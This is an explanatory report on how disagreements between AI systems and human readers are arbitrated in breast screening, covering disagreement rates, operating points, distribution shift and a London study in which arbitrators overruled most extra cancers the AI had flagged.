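# How disagreements between AI and human readers are resolved in breast screening and pathology, and what this implies for AI oversight

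## Double reading, arbitration and the places AI takes in them

Breast screening is the regular X-ray examination of women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. A standard examination produces four X-ray images, called mammograms, with two views of each breast. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads them. European programmes generally use double reading, in which two readers each judge from the same images whether the woman needs further tests. Settling a disagreement between them is called arbitration. Trials and some live programmes now give one of the readings to an AI system, so arbitration can mean a person resolving a disagreement between a colleague and the AI system.

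Cancer is rare among the women who attend screening. England's programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high*, 2026). Wales found 9.8 cancers per 1,000 in 2023-24, with a recall rate of 3.6% (Public Health Wales, *Breast Test Wales Annual Statistical Report 2023-24*, 2026). A reader sees on average about one cancer in every hundred examinations, and this rarity causes much of the difficulty of reading and arbitration.

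### One woman's path through the programme

In England, the NHS invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. The first reader, who may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer, studies a woman's four images, compares them with any from her last visit, and either passes the examination as normal or flags it. A second reader then does the same. If neither flags it, she gets a normal result. If only one flags it, the examination is a discordant case and goes to arbitration. If both flag it, some centres send her straight to further tests, while others put the case through arbitration too.

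The arbitrators see the earlier readers' opinions and any suspicious areas the readers marked on a diagram. If they recall a woman, she goes to an assessment clinic for further tests. Under England's official *Breast screening care pathway*, a team of specialists discusses her case if the clinic takes a core biopsy, a thin cylinder of tissue that a pathologist examines for cancer. She returns to routine screening if the result is benign and goes on to treatment if cancer is diagnosed. In exceptional cases, the result is inconclusive and the clinic sees her again after a year.

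Women whom the programme does not recall get no further test, so a missed cancer shows up only later. An interval cancer is one found between a negative screen and the next one due, usually because the woman has noticed a symptom. A next-round cancer is found at the following screen. Neither necessarily means that the readers made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal, even in hindsight, in the other 69%. A smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, covered 46 interval cancers that followed tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices.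 Radiologists classed 17% as missed and 41% as correctly read, and saw only minimal signs in the rest.

### What the measures count

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 examinations from 22 English centres, each with two readers who reported that they had not seen one another's opinions. The data are from 2012 to 2014, but the cancer rate, 8.8 per 1,000, is close to today's. Scaled to 10,000 women, the outcomes look like this:

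| | Cancer found at this screen | Interval cancer | Next-round cancer | No cancer known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 88 | 0 | 0 | 310 | 398 |
| Not recalled | 0 | 20 | 62 | 9,520 | 9,602 |
| Total | 88 | 20 | 62 | 9,830 | 10,000 |

The two zeros in the top row are a simplification, because a few women with later cancers had gone to the clinic and been cleared. About 10% of the women have no record from the following round, so the true number of next-round cancers is probably somewhat higher.

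Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers, or the programme as a whole, catch. It depends heavily on which cancers count. Counting only cancers that emerged at the screen or in the interval after it, the programme caught 88 of 108, or 81%. Adding the next-round cancers lowers the figure for the same readings to 88 of 170, or 52%. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women for 39 months and so treat a sensitivity of around 50% as the expected result. The reference standard is the evidence that counts as the truth, and the choice of standard matters a good deal when comparing AI with people. If it includes only cancers that human readers found, an AI gets no credit for finding a cancer that they missed.

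Specificity is the share of cancer-free women who are not recalled, here 9,520 of 9,830, or 96.8%. The positive predictive value (PPV) of recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 88 of 398, or 22%. Even when specificity is high, a small change in it can make a large difference to workload and worry. If it fell by one percentage point, another 98 cancer-free women in every 10,000 screened would be recalled, increasing recalls by about a quarter.

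The same dataset shows how often the readers agreed on women with cancer, counting every cancer known by the end of the next round. Per 10,000 women, both readers flagged 315, of whom 81 had cancer. One reader but not the other flagged a further 355, of whom 17 had cancer. Neither flagged the remaining 9,330, of whom 73 had cancer. Roughly one in twenty of the discordant cases that an arbitrator would review was therefore a cancer. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports a similar rate in live practice at one Northern Irish unit, where 815 discordant cases went to consensus meetings over two years, 312 of the women were recalled and 40 cancers were found.

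### Who arbitrates, and which cases

Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) allows either a single third reader or a panel. Arbitrators should normally have more than two years' experience of screening and read over 5,000 films a year. They should also work in the assessment clinic and review interval cancers, which gives them feedback on how such decisions turn out. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed an English trial in which 13 of the 46 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group of two or more.

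The guidance also points out that arbitration can raise specificity and lower the recall rate but cannot raise sensitivity. Arbitrators see only the cases that somebody has flagged, so 73 of the 170 cancers in the English figures above would never have reached them. They can dismiss false alarms, but they also dismiss some cancers. Warren and colleagues had pairs of readers arbitrate afresh on the opinions of two human readers. Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader had flagged, arbitration raised specificity from 91.3% to 96.5% and lowered sensitivity from 55.7% to 48.0%.

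UK centres follow two main protocols, arbitrating either discordant cases only or every flagged case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes five UK services. The three that arbitrated only discordant cases sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of examinations to arbitration, while the two that arbitrated every flagged case sent 5.6% and 12.1%. Final recall rates ranged from 3.2% to 4.9% and did not split by protocol.

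Readers seem to adjust how readily they flag cases according to the review that follows. Warren and colleagues studied two London centres. At one, only discordant cases went to arbitration, and the two human readers' combined flags had a specificity of 93.6%. At the other, where every flagged case was reviewed further, it was 88.8%. After arbitration, the figures were 96.4% and 96.6% respectively. Presumably readers flag more freely when they know that colleagues will review every flag. A flagging threshold for an AI reader that suits one protocol may therefore send more cases to arbitration than the other can handle.

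### Whether the second reader sees the first opinion

A second reader adds value by examining the images independently. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied a Dutch region where the two readers worked blind to each other. They found that adding the second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. A second reader who can see the first reader's opinion may be less independent.

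English breast screening centres differ on whether the second reader can see the first reader's opinion. Of the 43 centres that Cooper and colleagues could analyse, 14 blinded the second reader, 23 did not and 6 did both. When blinding is on, the software shows only the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion. Across 1.1 million women, seeing the first opinion apparently made second readers more likely to agree when the first reader had flagged a woman, but not when the first reader had passed her. Among women at their first screen, unblinded second readers flagged 74.7% of those the first reader had flagged, while blinded second readers flagged 69.8%. Both groups flagged 2.3% of those the first reader had passed.

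In a centre that arbitrates only discordant cases, a second reader who copies the first reader's flag creates an agreement, so the case skips arbitration and a false alarm that an arbitrator might have stopped leads to a recall. The outcomes are consistent with this. The recall rate after arbitration was 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without it, and the PPV of recall was 22.1% against 20.6%, with no clear change in cancers found. However, the study was observational, and first readers also flagged fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier opinion to copy, so some of the difference probably comes from the centres themselves.

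Blinding works differently in a programme without arbitration. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which every discordant case led to recall. Blinding raised sensitivity from 76% to 83%, but the extra disagreements also raised the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, surveyed 49 UK units and favoured blinded reading, partly because it best shows how each reader performs.

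The first reader's experience also matters. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) compared 81 pairings of 11 readers over 83,265 examinations at a Scottish service where second readers start out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more with first readers who were more experienced than they were, and less with those who were less experienced. The service had no record of who had looked. The study found no link between agreement and either recall or cancer detection, but with so few readers it could easily have missed one.

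### Where an AI can come in

An AI system for mammography is software trained on examinations with known outcomes. It scores each new examination for suspicion and usually draws boxes around the areas that raised the score. Its operating point is the score above which it flags a case. A lower operating point catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the choice partly determines how much work goes to arbitration. The operating point also needs revisiting. Kelly and colleagues set theirs on images from around 2016 and had to change it within weeks of installing the system in 2023 because it was flagging too many women.

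In the most studied arrangement, the AI is the second reader. It replaces one of the two people, and a human arbitrator settles its disagreements with the other. As third reader, the AI joins both people, and its flag can send an examination to arbitration even if both of them passed it. In triage, the AI scores the examination first, and the score determines how much human reading it gets, for instance one reader for a low score and two for a high one. As a safety net, the AI prompts another look at an examination that people have passed as normal if its score is very high. In pathology, an AI can give a biopsy slide a second read after the pathologist has recorded a diagnosis, and the pathologist reviews the slide again if the AI's result conflicts with that diagnosis.

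In most of these arrangements the AI cannot recall anyone by itself. For every 10,000 women, there were 73 cancers that neither human reader flagged, and these are the cancers an AI could add to those the programme already finds. Many of them may have been invisible at the time. For the others, a flag from the AI helps only if a person who looks at the same images, and may see nothing there, does not overrule it.

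Arbitration is therefore a small case of the problem addressed by scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems reliably on tasks they cannot fully judge themselves. These methods are hard to study because, when people cannot judge the work, there is often no way to find out whether they supervised it well. In screening, the AI gives an opinion, a person accepts or rejects it under a fixed protocol, and a biopsy or several years of follow-up then show, for thousands of such decisions, how often the person chose correctly. Screening is an easy case in some respects, because the question has a yes-or-no answer, the arbitrator has trained for years on the same task, and the AI offers a box on an image rather than an argument. The evidence also arrives unevenly. When the arbitrator upholds a flag, tests at the clinic usually show within weeks whether it was right,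 but a rejected flag leads to no test, and it can take three years to learn that the flag was right.

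## How often AI and human readers disagree

In European breast screening programmes, two human readers usually disagree on about 3% or 4% of examinations. When researchers replace one of them with an AI, the rate rises to about 4% in some studies and 18% in another. The rate depends on how readily the AI flags women, how rare cancer is, and how often the AI and the human make the same mistakes.

### An example with 10,000 women

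Two Danish studies of the same mammograms supply real numbers for an example. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran a commercial AI system called Lunit on 249,402 examinations that radiologists had already read. They set its operating point so that its specificity matched that of the first readers, at 97.7%. At that setting the AI caught 62.6% of the cancers that emerged at the screen or in the following two years, and the first readers caught 63.5%. The two were about equally accurate, yet they disagreed on 23% of the cancers. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, then simulated using the same AI as second reader, and it disagreed with the first reader on about 4.2% of all examinations. Scaled to 10,000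 women, these results imply roughly the following:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 42 | 25 | 67 |
| Only the AI flags | 9 | 201 | 210 |
| Only the first reader flags | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| Neither flags | 21 | 9,492 | 9,513 |
| Total | 82 | 9,918 | 10,000 |

The AI flags 210 women whom the first human reader does not, and 9 of them have cancer, or about one in 23. The first reader flags 210 whom the AI does not, and 10 of them have cancer. Of the 67 women whom both flag, 42 have cancer. Cancer-free women outnumber women with cancer by about 120 to one, so a reader who wrongly flags only 2.3% of the cancer-free women still raises far more false alarms than there are cancers to find.

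An arbitrator who rejected every flag raised only by the AI, without looking at the images, would be right about 96% of the time but would miss every cancer that only the AI had flagged.

Disagreement also depends on how much the readers' errors overlap, since two readers who made identical mistakes would never disagree. In the example, the AI and the first reader share 25 false alarms per 10,000 women, compared with about 5 expected by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. By the same arithmetic, the two human readers in the Danish data shared at least 60, and they disagreed on only 3.0% of examinations. The AI's false alarms overlap less with a human reader's than a second human's do, which explains most of the extra disagreement. One likely reason is that this AI judged only the current images, while radiologists normally compare them with earlier ones.

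Some of the 201 false alarms may also have been early signs of cancer. When Kühl and colleagues extended the follow-up to include cancers found at the next screen or up to seven years later, the PPV rose from 18.4% to 22.6% for the AI's flags and from 18.7% to 20.2% for the first readers'. But a cancer found years later may be unrelated to the spot the AI marked, so the longer follow-up probably counts some of the AI's flags as correct when they were right only by chance.

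### What moving the operating point does

Lowering the operating point mostly adds flags that only the AI raises, because the human reader clears nearly all of the additional women. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, measured the effect on 257,671 examinations from the same Danish region, using another product, Transpara, which scores each examination from 0 to 10. At an operating point of 9.71, the AI was as specific as the first readers but caught fewer of the cancers, 58.6% against 63.7%. Lowering the operating point to 9.57 brought the AI's sensitivity level with the first readers'. Per 10,000 women, that small change added about 4 cancers and about 130 false alarms to the AI's flags.

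Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, tested a larger increase in the share of examinations flagged by the same product, using 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Norway sends every flagged examination to a consensus discussion, so its figures include cases on which both readers agreed. The AI was set to flag 5.8% of examinations, the same share as the average radiologist, and then 10.1%. The more sensitive setting sent another 4,670 cases to discussion. Fewer than one in a hundred of these involved cancer, with 8 cancers that the programme had found at the screen and 23 women who later had interval cancers.

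The highest disagreement rate comes from *Role of AI in Breast Screening*, a poster by Sharma from the software company Kheiron, which makes the AI system Mia. Mia and the first human reader disagreed on 7,333 of 40,588 mammograms from three UK centres, while the two human readers had disagreed on 1,216. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) is a larger journal study of Mia, covering 275,900 examinations from the UK and Hungary. Kheiron part-funded it, and several Kheiron employees are among its authors.

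| Simulation | How readily the AI flags | Arbitration with two humans | Arbitration with a human and the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhakim and colleagues, Denmark, Lunit | As specific as the first reader | 3.0% | 4.0% replacing the first reader, 4.2% replacing the second |
| Elhakim and colleagues, Denmark, Transpara | As specific as the first reader | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| The same | As sensitive as the first reader | 2.9% | 5.1% |
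| Larsen and colleagues, Norway, all flagged cases | Flags 5.8% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| The same | Flags 10.1% | 8.8% | 14.2% |
| Sharma, Ng and colleagues, UK and Hungary | Specificity of 89% to 96%, depending on the site | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Sharma, UK | Specificity of 87.2%, against 96% for the first reader | 3.0% | 18.1% |

The AI's specificity accounts for most of this spread. An AI as specific as a human reader adds about one percentage point to the arbitration rate. In the poster, Mia wrongly flagged about three times as many cancer-free women as the first reader did, and using it multiplied the arbitration rate by six. The poster's 18.1% is somewhat uncertain, because its accuracy figures would produce disagreement on only about 17% of cases even if Mia and the first reader had never raised the same false alarm. The specificity figures may cover only a subset of the women. The journal study's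 12.3% is better documented, but it pools UK sites, where Mia's specificity was 89% to 90%, with Hungarian sites, where it was 96%, so the UK figure alone was probably higher.

### The five-service UK study

In the most detailed recent study, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI on the examinations of 115,973 women from five UK services. After 39 months of follow-up, the women had 2,001 known cancers, with 876 found at that screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next round. The AI had a sensitivity of 0.541 and a specificity of 0.943, compared with 0.437 and 0.952 for the first readers. It flagged 6.5% of the women, and the first readers flagged 5.5%.

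The pattern reversed among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. The AI flagged fewer of them than the first readers did (7.1% versus 11.8%) and found at least as many of the cancers. This fits the idea that much of the disagreement at later visits occurs because human readers dismiss suspicious areas that have not changed since the last screen.

The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers and a quarter of the next-round cancers. Its box covered the actual lesion in 58.1% of the flagged interval cancers and 53.1% of the flagged next-round cancers. In the others, it would have drawn the arbitrator's attention to the wrong spot.

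Kelly and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. The number of human screening reads before arbitration fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The drop was less than half because examinations that the AI could not process still needed two human readers. Arbitration reads rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408, or from about 6% to 10% of women. The study counted each arbitration as five ordinary reads, based on earlier timings of 132 seconds for an arbitration and 25 for an ordinary read. By that measure, the extra arbitrations took up about a fifth of the time saved on screening reads, and total reading time fell by 32.1%. The people who save time may not be the ones who do the extra arbitrations, since some services let radiographers read screens but not arbitrate.

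The 60.3% is an average over services with different protocols. Warren and colleagues tested the same AI at two of these services. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the service that arbitrated only cases on which readers disagreed, and by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the service that arbitrated every flagged case. The latter already reviewed every case that a second human reader flagged, so the AI's flags largely replaced that reader's.

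The human and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, and missed 40 that two humans had caught. Of these, 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40 were invasive or high-grade, which are the more dangerous kinds.

### What the simulations assume about arbitration

The 231 cancers counted as "caught" in those last figures are ones that a human or the AI would have flagged. Kelly and colleagues used historical data and did not simulate arbitration decisions, so they could only count the cases and cancers that would have reached arbitration or the assessment clinic under each arrangement. An arbitrator could still have dismissed any cancer that only the human or only the AI flagged. The reported gains in detection, 17.7% or 20.2% depending on the protocol, are therefore best read as upper limits. Most of the gain disappeared when Warren and colleagues had real readers arbitrate.

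Other simulations do produce a final decision, but they have to assume part of it, because no arbitrator ever considered the women whom the AI flagged and both human readers had passed. Sharma, Ng and colleagues used the historical second reader's opinion in these cases, which was always to pass the woman. Under this rule, the AI can never add a recall, or detect an extra cancer, unless the second reader or the original arbitrator supported recall. Of the 111 interval cancers that Mia flagged, only 27 led to a recall in the simulation. They acknowledge that the rule probably understates what the AI would detect in practice. It also explains why the poster reported a recall rate of 4%, the same as with two humans, despite disagreement on 18.1% of cases.

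Elhakim and colleagues objected that using the second reader's opinion makes the two arrangements look more alike than they are, so they gave the missing cases to a simulated arbitrator with the same accuracy as the real ones. This may err in the other direction. The real Danish arbitrators recalled 91.2% of the women with cancer whose cases reached them, but in each of those cases a human reader had already seen something suspicious. An arbitrator is unlikely to do as well on cancers that two human readers have missed.

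The counts of disagreements are much more reliable than the detection rates because they require only the AI's score and an opinion a human reader actually gave. They still assume that human readers would flag cases as they did before when working with an AI, and that the AI would perform on new images as it did on old ones.

### Why the rate changes in live use

Kelly and colleagues tested the second assumption by connecting their AI to two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. It read the examinations of 9,266 women within minutes of the screen, but staff did not act on its results. For roughly the first two weeks, its operating points were still based on images from around 2016. In that period, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service, compared with 3.8% flagged by first readers, and 12.3% at the other, compared with 5.3%.

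The team had wanted to keep the AI's flag rate within two percentage points of the first reader's and arbitrations below 2.5 times their usual number. After the team raised both operating points, the AI's flag rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the flag-rate target, but only to 10% at the second, where first readers were flagging 4.7%.

This is a case of distribution shift, a change between the data used to tune a system and the data it is used on. The AI could still tell cancers from healthy tissue as well as before. In both the old and the new images, it scored a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than a randomly chosen healthy one about 98% of the time, counting only cancers found at screening. But its scores had moved relative to the cut-off. One probable cause was newer X-ray equipment. In the historical data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a more recent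 Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. Human readers were also flagging fewer cancer-free women than in 2016, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

Other British services have seen similar rates. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of Mia flagged 14.6% of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, compared with 13.0% in earlier data from the same site. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating it before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes a silent test of an AI product on 9,547 cases at Derby and Burton. The AI flagged 13.6% of cases, even though the team had calibrated its thresholds on more than 23,000 recent local cases. The AI alone flagged 11.9%,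 and the human readers alone flagged 1.5%.

A service that recalibrates its AI can measure only some of the effects. The London team had to rely on the flag rate because the two services found just 73 cancers during the whole test, too few to measure sensitivity from one fortnight to the next. Even the flag rate varied from week to week with the mix of women attending. The Aberdeen study offers rare data on the trade-off between reviewing fewer flagged cases and finding more cancers, because senior readers reviewed all 1,345 cases that the AI flagged and routine reading had not recalled. A stricter operating point would have cut these cases to 896 but missed one of the 11 extra cancers that the reviews found.

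## What arbitrators do when AI and a reader disagree

Warren and colleagues had working NHS readers arbitrate disagreements between an AI and a human reader to see how many of the cancers flagged by the AI they would uphold. The arbitrators dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had flagged. After arbitration, one human and the AI found about as many cancers as two humans.

### How the study worked

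The researchers took past mammograms, mostly from 2016, from 50,000 women at two London centres. They could analyse 45,602 of them, with 39 months of follow-up. Every woman was in both arms of the study. The human arm used the two readers' original opinions. The AI arm kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the output of Google's AI, the same system that Kelly and colleagues tested.

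One centre arbitrated only discordant cases and the other arbitrated every flagged case, as each usually did. This produced 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers, working in pairs, settled them. They had 13.5 years of experience on average, but only one had used AI before. They trained with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision next to the true answer, followed by a short pilot.

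The arbitrators first looked at the woman's current images and, where available, those from her previous screen. In the human arm, they then saw both readers' written opinions and the diagrams on which the readers had marked suspicious areas. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's paperwork and the AI's version of the images at the same time. The AI drew a box around each area that scored above its operating point. It did not show a score for the box or the examination, name the type of abnormality, or give a reason. The arbitrators could always tell which opinion came from the AI.

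Each pair then decided whether to recall the woman and, if so, drew their own box around the suspicious area. These decisions did not affect anyone's care. For 954 women, the paperwork gave the human reader's opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. Leaving these women out did not change the main result.

The researchers had the human arm arbitrated afresh rather than comparing the AI arm with the centres' decisions from years earlier. By definition, the original arbitration had not dismissed any of the 352 cancers found at the original screen. When new pairs arbitrated on the same two human opinions, they dismissed 26 of these cancers. A comparison with the historical decisions would have credited the human arm with all 352 cancers and made the AI arm look worse than it was.

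### How many cancers survived arbitration

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. The difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) could easily be due to chance. Specificity was 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. The study's aim was to show that the AI arm was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure, and the results easily met that criterion.

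In the AI arm, at least one reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration. For next-round cancers, the figure fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. In the human arm, the figures started much lower and fell less, from 15.4% to 5.9% for interval cancers and from 12.8% to 5.5% for next-round cancers.

Dividing sensitivity after arbitration by sensitivity before it gives the share retained, a simple way to compare the arms. For interval cancers in the AI arm, this is 8.8 divided by 32.4, or 27%. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of women and adds the same calculation for false alarms.

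| | Human arm: flagged, then recalled | Share retained | AI arm: flagged, then recalled | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screen (352) | 352, then 326 | 93% | 349, then 325 | 93% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 21, then 8 | 38% | 44, then 12 | 27% |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 30, then 13 | 43% | 80, then 19 | 24% |
| All cancers (723) | 403, then 347 | 86% | 473, then 356 | 75% |
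| No cancer (about 44,900) | about 3,900, then 1,570 | 40% | about 5,300, then 1,440 | 27% |

The share retained reflects the whole procedure, not just the arbitrators' decisions. The centre that arbitrated only discordant cases automatically recalled women whom both readers flagged, and these women count here as retained.

The AI arm was ahead of the human arm by 70 cancers before arbitration and by 9 afterwards. Interval and next-round cancers account for this drop. The AI arm had flagged 124 of them and the human arm 51, but after arbitration the AI arm recalled 31 and the human arm 21.

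The number of cancers recalled is the number the AI flags multiplied by the share arbitrators retain, so a better AI adds little if that share is low. If an improved AI flagged 174 interval and next-round cancers instead of 124, and arbitrators still retained a quarter of them, the programme would recall about 12 more. If arbitrators instead retained half of the 124 flagged by the existing AI, it would recall 31 more. The two factors are not fully independent, since arbitrators might retain a larger share of the cancers flagged by an AI with fewer false alarms or better-placed boxes.

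The last row of the table may be the most important. In the human arm, arbitration retained 41% of the interval and next-round cancers combined and 40% of the false alarms. In the AI arm, it retained 25% of the cancers and 27% of the false alarms. For cancers that the programme had originally missed, arbitration did about as well as recalling the same share of flagged women at random. There were too few cancers to rule out a modest ability to tell them from false alarms, but enough to rule out a large one.

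Some of this follows from how the groups are defined. If the original arbitrators recognised a flagged cancer and the clinic confirmed it, it counted as found at the screen, so the interval and next-round cancers are ones that people had already failed to recognise at least once. But an AI has to add cancers of this kind if screening is to find more than it does now.

### What happened to the simulated gain

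Kelly and colleagues had simulated upper limits of 17.7% and 20.2% for the gain in detection. Counted in a similar way, the AI arm in the arbitration study was 17% ahead of the human arm. After real arbitration, it was less than 3% ahead, and the upper end of the confidence interval corresponds to a gain of only about 7%.

*Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024) modelled how the number of cancers found depends on the arbitrator's accuracy, using 108,970 screens from Western Australia. In 20,120 of them, a radiologist and an AI disagreed and there was no real arbitration decision to use. The researchers assigned recall decisions to these screens at random, varied how accurate the decisions were, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. To be confident of finding more cancers than the existing programme, the arbitrators had to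 recall at least 63% of the interval cancers in these cases, even if they recalled every cancer that the programme had found at the screen. If they recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers, they needed to recall at least 91% of the interval cancers. The London arbitration retained far fewer of its interval cancers, 27%, although the thresholds do not transfer exactly because the AI and the programme were different.

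The AI brought one measurable improvement, at the centre that arbitrated only discordant cases. The recall rate there was lower in the AI arm than in the human arm (3.7% vs 4.3%), and the PPV of recall was higher (20.7% vs 17.0%). There was no such difference at the centre that arbitrated every flagged case. The AI's false alarms overlap less with a human reader's than a second human's do, so more of the first reader's false alarms probably became disagreements, and an arbitrator could then stop them.

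### Rightly and wrongly overruled flags

Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. Thirteen of the cancers had been found at the original screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The AI also flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them (73.8%). The other 817 probably include some women whom the first reader had also flagged and whose cases did not go to arbitration.

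An arbitrator who overruled the AI was right 96% of the time, but nearly all flags raised only by an AI are false alarms. In the Danish example, rejecting every such flag without reviewing it would have been right just as often.

Arbitrators overruled the AI far less often on cancers found at the original screen than on false alarms. Of the roughly 332 such cancers that the AI had flagged, they overruled it on only 13. But they overruled it on 80 of the roughly 105 interval and next-round cancers it had flagged, or 76%, which is close to the 74% for false alarms.

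Accepting every AI flag would not have been a good alternative. It would have recalled 2,400 more women to reach the 93 with cancer, or one cancer for every 26 extra recalls. The recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%, and the assessment clinics would still have had to find the cancers. Only 584 of the 8,732 cases that arbitrators saw involved cancer, so their strictness was reasonable on average. But they had no way to tell which of the AI's flags deserved an exception.

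Arbitrators also dismissed cancers that human readers had flagged. They dismissed 56 cancers in the human arm and 117 in the AI arm. By subtraction, 24 of those 117 had been flagged only by the first human reader.

### Why arbitrators dismissed the 93 cancers

Experts who had not taken part in the arbitration marked where each cancer was, or where it later appeared. They could do this for 84 of the 93 women:

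| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| The cancer, with other boxes elsewhere | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the 36 women whose cancer the AI had not marked, the AI had drawn a box around something else, and the arbitrators may well have been right to judge that area harmless. This is the clearest explanation for any of the mistakes, and it applies to 43% of the women whose cancers had a known location.

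Extra boxes may have distracted arbitrators in other cases. The 93 examinations had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes each, compared with 0.52 across all examinations with cancer and 0.12 across those without. This is weak evidence that extra boxes discredited a correct one, because the 36 examinations in which every box was misplaced raise the average on their own. A better indication is that 20 women had a box on the cancer and at least one elsewhere.

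Earlier images probably contributed to these mistakes too. Arbitrators had them for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Comparing images over time usually helps, but some cancers grow slowly, and an arbitrator who sees no change may dismiss one. The arbitrators also knew that the AI did not use earlier images, which gave them another reason to discount its opinion. They reported that earlier images changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cancers that had them (about 46 women), compared with 60.0% of all AI-arm cases that had them. The images therefore seem to have been influential in general, not especially in the mistakes.

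For the remaining 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, so neither a misplaced box nor a surplus one can explain why arbitrators dismissed these cases. In some, there may have been almost nothing to see. Unlike the arbitrators, the experts who marked the locations knew where the cancer had later appeared. In the Swiss review by Subelack and colleagues, radiologists found nothing abnormal on 69% of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers, even in hindsight.

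Another possibility is that the arbitrators could not see why the AI had marked the spot. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the study, calls for research on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. Readers' survey answers fit this explanation. Of the 21 who replied, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, four trusted it moderately, one trusted it very much and one not at all. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer), and twelve thought it unreliable when earlier images existed.

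The arbitrators were also dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This difference adds little, since people who have just overruled an opinion will naturally say they are dissatisfied with it.

Low trust in the AI cannot fully explain the missed cancers, because arbitration in the human arm, which involved no AI, also lost 30 of the 51 interval and next-round cancers that a reader had flagged. Arbitration in the AI arm retained a smaller share of flagged cancers, but also a smaller share of false alarms. If arbitrators had simply trusted the AI more, they would probably have recalled more women with cancer and more without it. Explanations of the AI's output would help only if they were more convincing when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the study did not test any.

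Warren and colleagues suggest several changes to what arbitrators see, including a confidence value for each box and a label for the type of abnormality. The confidence value seems easiest to supply, because the AI already computes a score for every box but doesn't display it. They also suggest telling readers afterwards whether the AI's flags were correct. The arbitrators had seen true outcomes for their practice cases but not for the thousands of real cases they read, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

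### Whether a misplaced box counts as being right

The figure of 93 is a case-level measure, which counts the AI as right whenever it flagged a woman who had cancer, wherever it drew the box. A lesion-level measure also requires the box to be on the cancer. In this study, a box counted if its overlap with the experts' box was at least a tenth of the total area the two boxes covered. A radiologist checked the borderline cases by eye.

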